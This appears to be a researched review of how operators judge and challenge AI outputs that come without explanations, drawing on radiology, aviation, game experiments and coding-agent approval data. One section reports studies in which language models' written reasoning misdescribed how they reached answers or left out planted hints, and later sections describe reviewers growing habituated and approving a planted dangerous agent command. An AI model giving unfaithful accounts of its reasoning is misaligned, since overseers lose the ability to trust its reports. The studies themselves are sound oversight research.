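# How human operators understand and challenge AI decisions without system-provided explanations

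## What operators see, and what counts as an explanation

People in many kinds of work now receive outputs from AI systems without reasons. For example, a bank employee gets a risk score for a loan applicant, and a radiologist gets a mark on a scan. Both are *operators*, people who use an AI system's output in their work and can act on it or reject it. Operators judge these outputs using their knowledge of the task, their training and their past experience of the system. Since the 2010s, a large research field has studied the explanations that designers could add. The problem of how operators manage without explanations is older, and it is still common with much current software.

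A radiologist may open a chest X-ray and find that software has marked a spot in the left lung, with no score or text. The FDA, the US medical device regulator, describes detection software in its guidance as intended to "identify, mark, highlight" or otherwise direct attention to parts of an image that may reveal abnormalities. McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, reviewed 104 AI products for interpreting medical images that the FDA cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. Most show even less than a mark, since 59% were triage products, which flag a whole case for early review without pointing to a location. Another 19% were detection products, which place marks. When the reviewers sorted the products by type of explanation, the largest group offered none.

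### Four questions about one mark

The radiologist can ask four questions. What will the software do on the next film, or on one that shows a pacemaker? Why did it mark this spot? Is there really a lesion there? May I ignore the mark? People call answering any of these "understanding the system", but each question requires different knowledge, and a person can answer one without knowing the answers to the others.

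For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about chest X-ray software, and all four questions came up. One radiologist said that training lets doctors guess where false positives are likely to occur. A developer thought radiologists didn't need to understand the whole model but did need to know why it flags something. Another radiologist stressed the need to know enough to check whether the AI is right, and a colleague described doctors who accept a wrong output because they are "afraid to argue with it". The interviews lasted only 20 to 30 minutes and nobody observed the doctors at work, but their accounts do show that people in the job already distinguish between these questions.

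Aviation has better evidence that a person can predict a system without being able to explain it. Hutchins (2012), in *Measuring Change in Pilots' Conceptual Understandings of Autoflight*, followed 15 airline pilots moving to the Airbus A320, from their first days of training to about 18 months of regular flying, though only seven gave the last interview. The pilots had most of their conceptual trouble with the automatic descent modes. In one of these, the computer works out a vertical path that the aircraft can fly at the planned speeds with its engines at idle. After 18 months the pilots had still not fully grasped that idea. Yet a lecture slide on pilots at the same stage, *After 18 months in service*, records that they knew when to expect the automation to work well and when to expect problems. Their *mental model*, the working picture a person uses to predict what a system will do and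 where it will fail, was good enough for planning a flight even though it was not detailed enough for explaining one.

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe (2017) asked 202 airline pilots to explain why aircraft automation had behaved unexpectedly in five events. The share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19% to 86% across the events, and it fell as the automation grew more complex. Although time in the cockpit teaches pilots a good deal about what to expect, neither flight experience nor experience with automation was related to how well they explained the events.

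*Verification*, checking whether an output is correct, is a separate matter again. The radiologist may look at the marked spot and recognise a nipple shadow or a heart monitor lead, both of which the Thai radiologists named as recurrent false alarms. She then knows that the mark is wrong, but not what in the image triggered it. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied how radiologists in three departments of a US hospital dealt with opaque AI tools. The radiologist can verify the mark because the evidence is in front of her, whereas a bank employee assessing an applicant cannot check for a default that lies three years ahead.

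A person can also know that an output is right and be badly mistaken about why the system produced it. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, retells a probably apocryphal story about a neural network that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. The photographs of friendly tanks were all taken on a sunny day and those of enemy tanks on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to distinguish the weather. Anyone checking its answers against those photographs would have found nothing wrong, but someone who knew the reason for its answers could have predicted that it would fail on the first enemy tank in sunshine. The questions are therefore related, because a true answer to "why" can improve a person's predictions, especially for cases unlike any the system has processed before.

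Whether operators are allowed to act against a system does not depend on any of this knowledge. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. The managers' presence did not change what the operators understood about the controller, but it determined whether they could carry out an *override*, a decision to act against the system's output.

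### Opaque to whom

Zednik takes a definition of opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which Zednik interprets as the steps or states that the person could cite to explain the output. Opacity therefore depends on the person as well as the machine, although writers on AI often call a system "opaque" or a "black box" as if this were a property of the machine alone. The same program can be opaque to a radiologist and less so to an engineer, and less opaque to the radiologist next year than today. Even the engineer may not be much better off, because developers of a neural network can read every one of its learned numbers and still be unable to say how those numbers interacted to turn a particular image into a particular mark.

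People may be unable to understand an AI decision for several reasons. A company may keep its method secret, which Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, list among the social problems of explaining AI. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) distinguishes two other causes, a person's lack of technical knowledge and a mismatch between how the machine processes information and how people reason. A well-made explanation can help with either of these, but a secret method stays secret unless its owner agrees to disclose it or is forced to.

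What a person needs to know about an AI system depends on their role, as Zednik illustrates with a bank's loan-risk system. The teller who enters the data must know that the date of birth goes in as year, month, day. The back-office employee who decides on the loan must know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. The applicant is the *decision subject*, the person the decision is about, and needs to know which facts counted against them, such as a low income. European data protection law may entitle them to this information. The designer, who repairs or improves the system, needs to know the internal variables that lead from input to output, which would be of little use to anyone else in the bank. Zednik reserves the word "operator" for the teller and calls the person who decides an "executor". A radiologist usually fills both roles, and "operator" in the wider sense covers both.

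Designers and operators do not always agree on what operators need. In the Thai interviews, the AI experts proposed telling doctors about the model's training data and origin. The radiologists wanted urgent findings first, known weaknesses stated, and an uncluttered screen. Operators also differ among themselves. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022) reports on two factories considering a system that recommends machine settings. Many operators might not care for explanations as long as the settings were correct, while others would check the reasons against their own mental model. Operators at one plant wanted explanations often, but those at the other would probably ask only after a defect.

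### What a system can supply

A *system-provided explanation* is information supplied with an output and presented as the reason the system produced it. Most of the explanations operators see are of five kinds.

*Feature weights* rank the inputs by how much each contributed to the output. In an example from *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Oncology*, a method called SHAP can show whether a cancer prognosis rested mainly on tumour size, the patient's age or a biomarker.

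A *heat map* does something similar for an image, colouring the regions that contributed most. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the network's answer, calculating how much each unit contributed to the activity in the layer after it, until it reaches the pixels. The map shows which pixels contributed to the answer, but as Zednik points out, it explains why they did only if together they look like something a person can recognise. Machine learning is valued partly for finding patterns that people do not recognise. Heat maps can also be unstable. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the FDA tested two heat-map methods on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion. When they lowered the radiation dose or rotated the image, the maps changed noticeably even though the detector's accuracy stayed stable.

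*Counterfactuals* show a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the bank would have approved this loan if the applicant had earned a little more. *Similar examples* are past cases that resemble the present one, shown beside it for comparison. Researchers discuss both far more often than manufacturers include them in products. McNamara and colleagues found no counterfactuals in the 104 products they reviewed, and only one product with similar examples.

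*Written reasoning* is now familiar from language models, which can write out a chain of steps before answering. It is the easiest kind to read but the hardest to trust as written. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies the factors that caused the output and correctly describes how they relate. The paper collects cases that fail this test. In one, researchers traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found that it partly used a kind of lookup table for sums of about that size, but its explanation described ordinary column addition with a carried digit. In another, researchers included an answer in the question as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

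Those models date from early 2025 or before, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes earlier findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An operator therefore has more reason to trust the steps of a long calculation than a paragraph justifying an answer the model could have given without that reasoning.

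The same gap can occur in any of the five kinds. Lago and colleagues measure *plausibility*, how well an explanation matches what a human expert would point to, separately from *fidelity*, how well it matches what the model did. A radiologist can judge plausibility but not fidelity by looking at the explanation, so a heat map that highlights the lung may reassure her for no good reason.

### Marks, scores, accuracy rates and manuals

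Some information is hard to classify as either output or explanation. McNamara and colleagues count a mark on an image as a form of explanation because it conveys the "where" behind a prediction. That is reasonable when the software's main output is a verdict on the whole scan, such as "suspected bleeding", and a box is added to support it. In detection software, the mark is itself the output that would need explaining, so the radiologist with her marked spot is working without an explanation.

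Authorities disagree about whether confidence scores count as explanations. Lago and colleagues list them among the forms of explainability. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report by a US expert committee, treats a system's confidence as part of what an operator needs to know about what the system is doing, and reserves "explainability" for backward-looking information about the logic or factors behind an output. The committee's distinction fits the four questions better. A score of 90% beside the mark helps an operator judge whether there is a lesion, but it gives no reason for thinking so and is therefore not an explanation. It is still evidence about the individual case, and it is more useful to her than a bare mark, provided the score is accurate and she reads it correctly. One of the Thai AI experts warned that a high score does not guarantee that the heat map is in the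 right place.

A published accuracy rate is even further from being an explanation, because it describes many past cases and not the one on the screen. It is also easy to misread. Suppose that software catches 90% of lesions and correctly leaves 90% of healthy films unmarked, and that 10 films in 1,000 contain a lesion. It will mark 9 of those 10, along with 99 of the 990 healthy films. Only 9 of the 108 marks, about one in twelve, are correct, which is fewer than most people would expect from "90% accurate". Five radiology societies say in their joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, that buyers may need stronger evidence of a model's performance if it provides poor explanations. Accuracy figures are therefore a substitute for explanation, and they belong with the evidence about whether outputs are right.

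Manuals are part of *familiarization*, the preparation in which a person learns how a particular system behaves. A good manual helps operators predict the software's behavior by describing what it looks for and where it is weak, but it is written before a particular patient's scan exists, so it cannot describe how the software handled that scan. Operators also cannot count on having a good manual. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* examined the public documents for 14 radiology products certified for sale in Europe. Eleven products had full information about intended use. The other three had incomplete descriptions of the input or output, and the documents for one lung product did not make clear how it would show a suspected pneumonia.

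### Before explainable AI

Operators learned to work with opaque machines through training and use long before anyone proposed building explanations into them. Bainbridge wrote about chemical and power plants where computers had taken over routine control and people remained to monitor it and step in when needed. She argued that the knowledge needed to step in develops only through use and feedback on how well it works. Operators who were taught it as classroom theory, without practice, would probably not understand or remember much of it. She worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. She also saw that operators who doubted a computer's decision could not trace back through it to find the step they disagreed with, unless designers made the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that a person could follow.

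Airline pilots met the same difficulty when computers entered the cockpit. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The crews were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected workload and errors. Pilots of that generation wanted to know what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next.

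Computer scientists were meanwhile building programs that could give reasons. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that worked from rules written by experts, could print the chain of rules behind its advice. According to the National Academies, this helped users trust and follow the program, though such explanations were often too long. Later systems that learned from data had no such rules to print. Research on explanation revived in the 2010s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded work on explaining deep neural networks under the name Explainable AI. Mueller and colleagues wrote their review for that programme. They thought one promising way to study a person's mental model was to have the person predict what the AI would decide, and then interview them about it.

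## Learning a system's habits and errors from experience

Asking a person to predict an AI's decisions, as Mueller and colleagues suggested, is a good test of their mental model because the model is largely a set of predictions. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, formalize this idea for people who accept or override a system's recommendations. The system's *error boundary* separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. They write this as a function f, which takes a case x and the system's output h(x) and returns "true" if the output is correct and "false" otherwise. The operator's mental model is a second function, m, which returns "true" for the cases in which the operator trusts the system. Wherever m and f disagree, the operator either accepts a wrong output or overrides a right one.

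The error boundary is different from the line the system draws between its answers. A loan system, for example, separates applicants it would approve from those it would refuse, and it can be wrong about people in both groups.

The operator and the AI system also work from different information. A doctor may know that a patient does not take the prescribed medicine, which the health record omits, while the software may have the latest laboratory trends. Two patients who look alike to the doctor can therefore be quite different in the software's data. She will see the software succeed with one and fail with the other, and she will be unable to tell such patients apart in advance.

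This definition covers only when a system fails and leaves out how it works, which people also form ideas about. Bansal and colleagues also treat trust as all or nothing, although they note that a fuller model could use a probability for each case and account for the system's stated confidence.

### Predict, see the result, revise

People build a mental model of a system by acting on a guess and seeing what happens. In the party game Hey Robot, players must get a smart speaker to say a particular word without saying it themselves. Villareale and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction*, recorded the questions and answers over one session of the game, treating each question as evidence of what the player then believed about the speaker. Players began with questions that would make sense to a person. For the word "flying", one asked how a bird travels.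 After some failures, they began to suspect that the speaker was picking out keywords rather than understanding whole sentences, so they made their questions more like web searches. To get "Jurassic Park", a player asked which film Richard Attenborough was in during the '90s.

Players who blamed a failure on their own wording tended to learn more about the speaker and build on what they learned. Those who decided that the speaker was simply bad at understanding them kept asking questions that made sense to themselves. This is slight evidence that blame affects learning, because it comes from one session of a party game, and players who were already learning well may have found it easier to blame their own wording. Villareale and Zhu also argue, independently of their data, that players can fail without serious consequences, whereas people who approve loans or diagnose patients have good reason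 to stay with what they know is safe, so they learn less about the system's limits.

Bansal and colleagues observed the same process in a more controlled experiment. They hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to play inspectors on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin classified each object as defective or not. The worker could accept Marvin's answer or press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16, so accepting paid off only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers couldn't judge the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

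For one worker, Marvin failed on every small circle and on nothing else. She lost money on a small red circle and learned to override Marvin on small red circles. She then made several mistakes on small blue circles before learning to override on those too. After losing money on another small red circle, she began overriding on all small circles, whatever their colour, and made no more mistakes. Her early model of Marvin's errors was too narrow. Overriding on every small shape would have been too broad and would have cost her the 4 cents for each small square that Marvin got right.

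### What makes errors learnable

Bansal and colleagues varied three things in this game, with 25 workers in each condition.

The number of conditions needed to describe Marvin's errors, called *parsimony*, affected how much workers earned. They earned more when Marvin failed on a single combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on either of two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less as the number of features per object rose, because there were more possible patterns to consider.

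The third, *stochasticity*, is how cleanly the pattern separates errors from successes. In the cleanest version, Marvin was always wrong on objects that fitted the pattern and always right on the rest. In two other versions, it was wrong on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted and still always right on the rest. Workers took longer to learn these versions, but the share who made the best choice rose over time and eventually reached 100%. In the last version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that didn't. Workers barely improved, and only about half made the best choice even late in the game.

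That last result probably overstates the difficulty somewhat. Accepting Marvin's answers outside the pattern was worth 4 cents a round in the clean version, but only 1 cent on average when 15% of those answers were wrong (0.85 × 4 minus 0.15 × 16), so workers had much less to gain from learning the pattern. In other respects, the conditions were favorable. Workers saw the true result immediately after every round, the objects had only a few visible features, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who were not trying.

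Most real systems resemble the last version more than the first. Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why errors look irregular to a system's user. The designers may have accepted some mistakes in borderline cases to keep the model simple. The system may rely on features the user cannot see. The outcome may also depend partly on chance, such as a borrower losing a job. By contrast, an airliner's autoflight computers follow fixed rules, which may help explain why the pilots Hutchins followed knew after 18 months when to expect trouble.

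*Beyond Accuracy* recommends that a developer choosing between two equally accurate models take the one whose errors are easier to learn, and says developers should sometimes accept slightly lower accuracy for that reason. A buyer cannot follow this advice from a published accuracy rate, which shows how often a model is wrong but not whether its errors form a pattern.

### When an update moves the errors

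Everything an operator learns this way is about one version of the system. In a companion study, also from 2019, Bansal and colleagues report that replacing a model with a more accurate one can make the person and the system perform worse together if the new model fails on cases the old one got right.

Suppose software misreads 20 of every 100 chest films, all of them from portable machines. A radiologist who has noticed this reads the portable films herself, correctly, and accepts the software's answer on the other 80, so all 100 readings are right. The manufacturer then releases a version that misreads only 10 films in 100, all of them ordinary films. If she keeps her old habits, she misses those 10 errors and continues to read the portable films unnecessarily. The software's accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, but the accuracy of the final readings has fallen from 100% to 90%.

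Bansal and colleagues measure this with a *compatibility* score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example, the score is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. Developers can raise it by penalizing new errors during training, particularly on the kinds of cases where users have learned to trust the system. Operators can do little to change the score, but manufacturers could publish it with each update to at least warn them that their experience is partly out of date.

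### Errors too rare to learn from

Unlike Marvin's workers, operators of a good system see few errors, which limits what they can learn however attentive they are. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases and the errors occur independently, about 37% of operators (0.99^100) would see no errors in their first 100 cases.

An operator who sees 100 cases without an error can be fairly sure that the system is wrong less than 5% of the time, because a system with a 5% error rate would produce such a run less than once in 150 attempts. But a system with a 0.1% error rate would produce one about 90% of the time, and a single run of 100 does little to distinguish it from a system with a 1% error rate. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one error at the 1% rate, an operator needs about 300 cases.

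A single error also doesn't reveal a pattern. The worker with the small circles needed several losses to find a rule with two conditions and no exceptions. At a 1% error rate, an operator has only about a 58% chance of seeing at least three errors in 300 cases. Each improvement to a very accurate system therefore makes its remaining errors harder to learn, because operators see fewer examples of them.

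### When the result never arrives

These calculations also assume that the operator recognises every error, which requires someone to find the right answer and tell them. In many jobs this happens for only some decisions. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, so an employee who overrides a recommendation to refuse eventually finds out whether the override was right, but one who overrides a recommendation to approve never does. Similarly, a plant operator who shuts down a pump because of a warning cannot find out whether it would have failed, and a radiologist who dismisses a mark may not hear about the cancer that another hospital finds two years later.

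When operators don't find out whether a system's output was correct, they can only compare it with their own opinion. They learn how often the system agrees with them rather than how often it is right. If they make the same mistake as the system, they see its output as correct, and if only they are wrong, they see it as an error.

Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, studied 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching short clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and judging whether the blood is flowing or stalled. The players judged some clips alone, then 80 more with recommendations from a simulated assistant. They saw the correct answer after each of the first 40 assisted decisions, but not after the last 40. The researchers fixed the assistant's accuracy at exactly 75% in both halves,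 but the players' average rating of its performance, on a five-point scale, rose from 2.45 after the half with feedback to 3.32 after the half without. Their ratings of themselves hardly changed.

Players who had just watched the assistant make ten mistakes in 40 clips thought more highly of it once nobody was pointing out its mistakes. The assistant performed equally well in both halves, so a change in its performance cannot explain the increase. Growing familiarity may explain some of it, because every player had the two halves in the same order.

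### What the Stall Catchers players missed

The same study tested whether players could tell what kind of mistakes the assistant made. The assistant made ten errors in each half. For one group, these were five missed stalls and five false alarms. For another, they were nine false alarms and one missed stall, and for the third, nine missed stalls and one false alarm. During the half with feedback, players could see each error as it happened.

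Few players noticed the pattern in the assistant's errors. When Inkpen and colleagues asked at the end whether players knew what types of errors the assistant made, 72% said they did not or were unsure. When asked to choose, 62% of players said it made equal numbers of errors on stalled and flowing vessels, whichever version they had used. In the two groups whose assistant made more errors on one type of vessel, 33 players answered. Nine of them identified the correct type, 21 chose "equal" and three chose the wrong type.

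In the group with many false alarms, the assistant's answer in each half was "flowing" 12 times, with one error, and "stalled" 28 times, with nine errors. A player who knew this could have accepted every "flowing" and rechecked every "stalled". But both answers were sometimes wrong, and Marvin's workers could hardly learn this kind of pattern even for money.

Average accuracy still rose from 66% when players worked alone to 73% with the assistant's recommendations, comparing the stages without feedback. The weakest players went from 51% to 67%, which was below the assistant's own 75%. Those in the middle rose from 68% to 74% on average, though 11 of those 33 got worse, and the nine strongest stayed at 88%. Players overruled about two thirds of the assistant's errors in the group where most were false alarms, compared with about half in the group with many missed stalls. Since most players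 could not say what the assistant got wrong, a better explanation than a mental model of the assistant is that they were good at recognising flowing blood, so they could see the error when it called a flowing vessel stalled.

People sometimes notice real patterns in an AI's errors without help. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports that, in a bird classification experiment, participants who had only the AI's recommendations described patterns of failure that were general but correct.

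### Expecting a machine to fail as a person would

Operators start with expectations formed by using other software and, above all, by dealing with other people. These expectations determine which patterns they look for in a system's behavior.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of explanations for a game-playing AI, run as part of DARPA's explainable AI programme. Players of the strategy game StarCraft II defended a base with two groups of soldiers and could hand one group to the AI. The researchers deliberately made the AI fail in about a third of the rounds. One planted rule made it stop attacking whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. No experienced player would think to check whether the number of soldiers was odd, even though this boundary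 is easy by the standard of the Marvin experiments, with two conditions and no exceptions.

The players had 50 to 100 hours of experience with the game and definite ideas about how a computer opponent behaves. Several decided after a few failures that the AI was terrible and were reluctant to use it at all. Others described it as they would a nervous teammate: "It is scared of the big enemies." Some understood the correct explanation of a failure but still rejected it because no human would fail that way. Druce and colleagues found no evidence that players' mental models or scores improved significantly through experience alone. They had an interest in that result because they designed the explanations they were testing, but they also report that these ideas were hard to change even when players were given the explanations.

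The researchers had earlier made a similar mistake. They had trained an AI to play the arcade game Amidar and watched it run towards an enemy and turn away at the last moment, apparently to dodge. When they removed the enemies, or coloured in parts of the board beforehand, its score collapsed. It had memorized good moves for common situations but learned no general rule about enemies. Nobody could have discovered this by watching any number of ordinary games. The researchers had to alter the game and see what happened, which operators can rarely do at work.

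Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose a more general account of such errors, in which people judge an AI by what is hard for humans. If it fails at something easy, they conclude that it is poor overall, and if it succeeds at something hard, they conclude that it is good. Their laboratory experiments found that this distorts people's beliefs in predictable ways and can lead people to adopt an AI when they shouldn't or reject one that would help. The inference is usually sound for a human colleague, since someone who can't add is unlikely to be good at calculus, but an AI that fails at an easy task may still be good at most others.

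### From one answer to the next

Language models' habits and errors are harder to learn from experience because people use the models for tasks that have little in common. Users can't try a model on every task, so they see a few answers and guess how it will do on the rest.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people use a language model's answer to one question to guess whether it will answer another correctly. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 responses, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles.

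For most pairs of questions picked at random, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. When their estimates did change, the changes were regular enough for a small language model trained on the survey to predict them fairly well. It predicted that a wrong answer had, on average, a 46% chance of changing someone's belief about another question, compared with 32% for a right answer. People thought that an AI that failed a simple question about colours would probably fail at chemistry too, but a right answer about colours did not persuade them that it knew any chemistry.

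Because people choose what to use a model for, a more capable model can give worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users of the first see its limits and give it only arithmetic, so every answer is right. Users of the second reasonably assume that it can do all three. If they give it equal numbers of each kind of problem, a third of its answers are wrong.

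The researchers then scored eight models on how well their successes and failures matched these expectations. GPT-4 scored best for a user who would rely on a model whenever it seemed more than 50% likely to be right, but worst for a cautious user who required 99%. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* presents this as evidence that larger models can create false confidence.

The reversal is real but very small. GPT-4 scored 0.379 at the 99% level, and the best of the eight, a much weaker model called Alpaca, scored 0.392. At that level, the score is roughly people's average doubt about the questions a model went on to get wrong, so they gave those questions about a 60% chance of a correct answer whichever model they were judging. Their difficulty in foreseeing errors is much more striking than the difference between models. The beliefs are also estimates from the small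 language model, based on a single earlier answer, and all eight systems are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so their users have fewer failures to learn from.

Later work suggests that people still expect AI models to behave like themselves. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), laboratory participants made a series of choices and also predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf. On average, their predictions were substantially closer to the human participants' choices than to GPT-4o's. The experiment tested preferences, which have no right answer, so it shows how people expect a model to behave but not where they expect it to make mistakes.

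But how hard a task is for humans is sometimes a useful guide to whether an AI will get it right. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The models did systematically better on predictions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible to make. The models' own ratings of confidence, difficulty and feasibility were poor guides to their accuracy. The experts judged only the tasks and didn't need to know anything about the models. Their ratings were useful because what was hard for a scientist was also hard for the models, which was not true of an AI that failed when there was an odd number of soldiers. An operator who relies on human difficulty as a guide needs some evidence that it works for the particular system and task.

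### Approving what an agent does

The largest records of how people change with experience now come from AI *agents*, programs that carry out a task in many steps and may ask permission along the way. Programmers use agents heavily, and their tools log every approval.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from the AI company Anthropic on its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. These differences may not come from learning,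 however, because people who disliked the agent may have given up long before their 750th session. The figures also do not show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people across 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each person had reviewed at least ten such changes. The overall approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything. About half of the reviewers became more approving of the AI agents' changes, 28% became less approving, and the rest stayed the same.

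Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. That evidence is weaker than it looks, since a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to comment on than one who sends it back. The agents also received updates during the period, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the code improved. Reviewers' *discrimination*, their ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, could have risen or fallen while approvals went up, because an approval rate measures only how ready they are to accept code.

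Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured one side of discrimination, whether people refuse a dangerous request. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent and replaced one of its permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The figure was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. The testers were working in a practice environment rather than on their own code, which probably made them less careful, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing such requests with an automated check. Still, the decline within sessions is what one would expect when errors are rare, because fifty harmless requests in a row had taught the testers, correctly, that nearly all requests are harmless.

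Anthropic found that in ordinary use, users accept 97% of an agent's requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work. Plans come up less often and contain more to disagree with, and users may want something different from what a plan offers. Researchers have mostly studied the two kinds of checking separately. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), little is known about whether developers who read an agent's code carefully also look carefully at the actions it asks to perform, or whether those who know more about security approve actions more carefully.

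## Checking a single output when no reasons are given

Knowing how a system usually behaves helps an operator judge how likely it is to be wrong, but she still has to decide about the output in front of her. Operators often verify the output and attempt *reconstruction*, working out why the system produced it, at the same time.

A radiologist in the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied verified what an output showed and reconstructed the reason for it in a single remark. Software for lung scans had marked two places that he had not. After a quick look, he said they were only parts of the chest bones, which can look like a nodule (a small lump that may be cancer). He verified that the places were bone by looking at the scan. He also assumed that the software had marked them because bone can look like a nodule, but nothing on the scan could confirm this reconstruction. Even if the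 software had reacted to some other feature, his reading of the scan would have been just as good.

Some clinicians at a US community hospital made this kind of mistake about how an AI system worked. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used a machine learning system that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can make organs fail. The system used patterns learned from past patients to combine a patient's history and current condition into a risk score. Some of the clinicians assumed that it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had done. Their mistake did not stop them from going to the bedside and judging whether the patient had sepsis.

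### How lung radiologists examined a mark

Starting in January 2019, Lebovitz and colleagues spent ten months and more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists in the chest, breast and children's departments of a large teaching hospital. They took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses, with and without AI, and held 33 interviews. Each department had a neural-network tool that had good published results and gave no reasons. The radiologists formed their own judgment before opening the tool's result. In all three departments, the result differed from their judgment in most of the observed cases and left them less certain.

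The chest radiologists were looking for nodules on CT scans, which show the body as a stack of thin cross-sections. A nodule appears as a small white circle, but a scan can contain hundreds of other white circles that are normal tissue or bone. Some nodules lie behind ribs, where they are hard to see. After a radiologist finished her own search and clicked an icon, the display jumped to the first place the software had marked with a circle.

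If the radiologist had not noted anything at the marked spot, she enlarged the area and scrolled through the neighbouring cross-sections. In their own searches, the radiologists scrolled this way to tell nodules from blood vessels, because a vessel continues from one image to the next while a nodule stops abruptly. She then changed the contrast to examine the spot's size, shape and density. If the patient had earlier scans, she checked them to see whether the spot had changed. One radiologist found that a three-millimetre nodule had been the same size five years before, and felt confident calling it harmless. Finally, she accepted the mark, overruled it or revised her opinion in some other way. One of her colleagues examined three marks he had not expected, rejected one and added the other two to his report.

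Lebovitz and colleagues call these steps "AI interrogation practices", meaning what experts do to relate an AI's conclusion to their own. In every step, the radiologists examined the patient's scan with methods they already used without AI, so the "interrogation" did not involve questioning the software. One radiologist wondered how the tool distinguished nodules from other spots. Nobody could tell her, and the department made its decisions without an answer.

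The circle made this possible by marking one place where the radiologist could check for a nodule. She had no similar way to check a scan that the software left unmarked. Radiologists were relieved when neither they nor the tool found a nodule, and one said she then felt "very comfortable" reporting that there were none. How far that comfort is justified depends on whether the radiologist and the tool miss different nodules. Suppose each misses 10 in every 100. If their misses are unrelated, they will both miss only about one of the 100, but if both miss the ones behind the ribs, they could both miss as many as 10.

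The chest radiologists thought the extra time they spent checking the marks was worthwhile. When a technical fault kept the results from loading for one scan, a radiologist messaged the technician, then phoned, and worked on another case while she waited. She eventually wrote her report without the tool, but she was reluctant to do so because it occasionally found something real that she had looked at and ignored.

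### Marks the breast radiologists dismissed

Each breast radiologist read images from more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each case on average. One extra minute per patient would add more than an hour and a half to the day. Their tool placed small symbols on the mammogram wherever it classified tissue as malignant, and it often marked places that the radiologist had not considered abnormal. The radiologists usually glanced at these symbols and moved on, which one of them described as "blowing off" the results.

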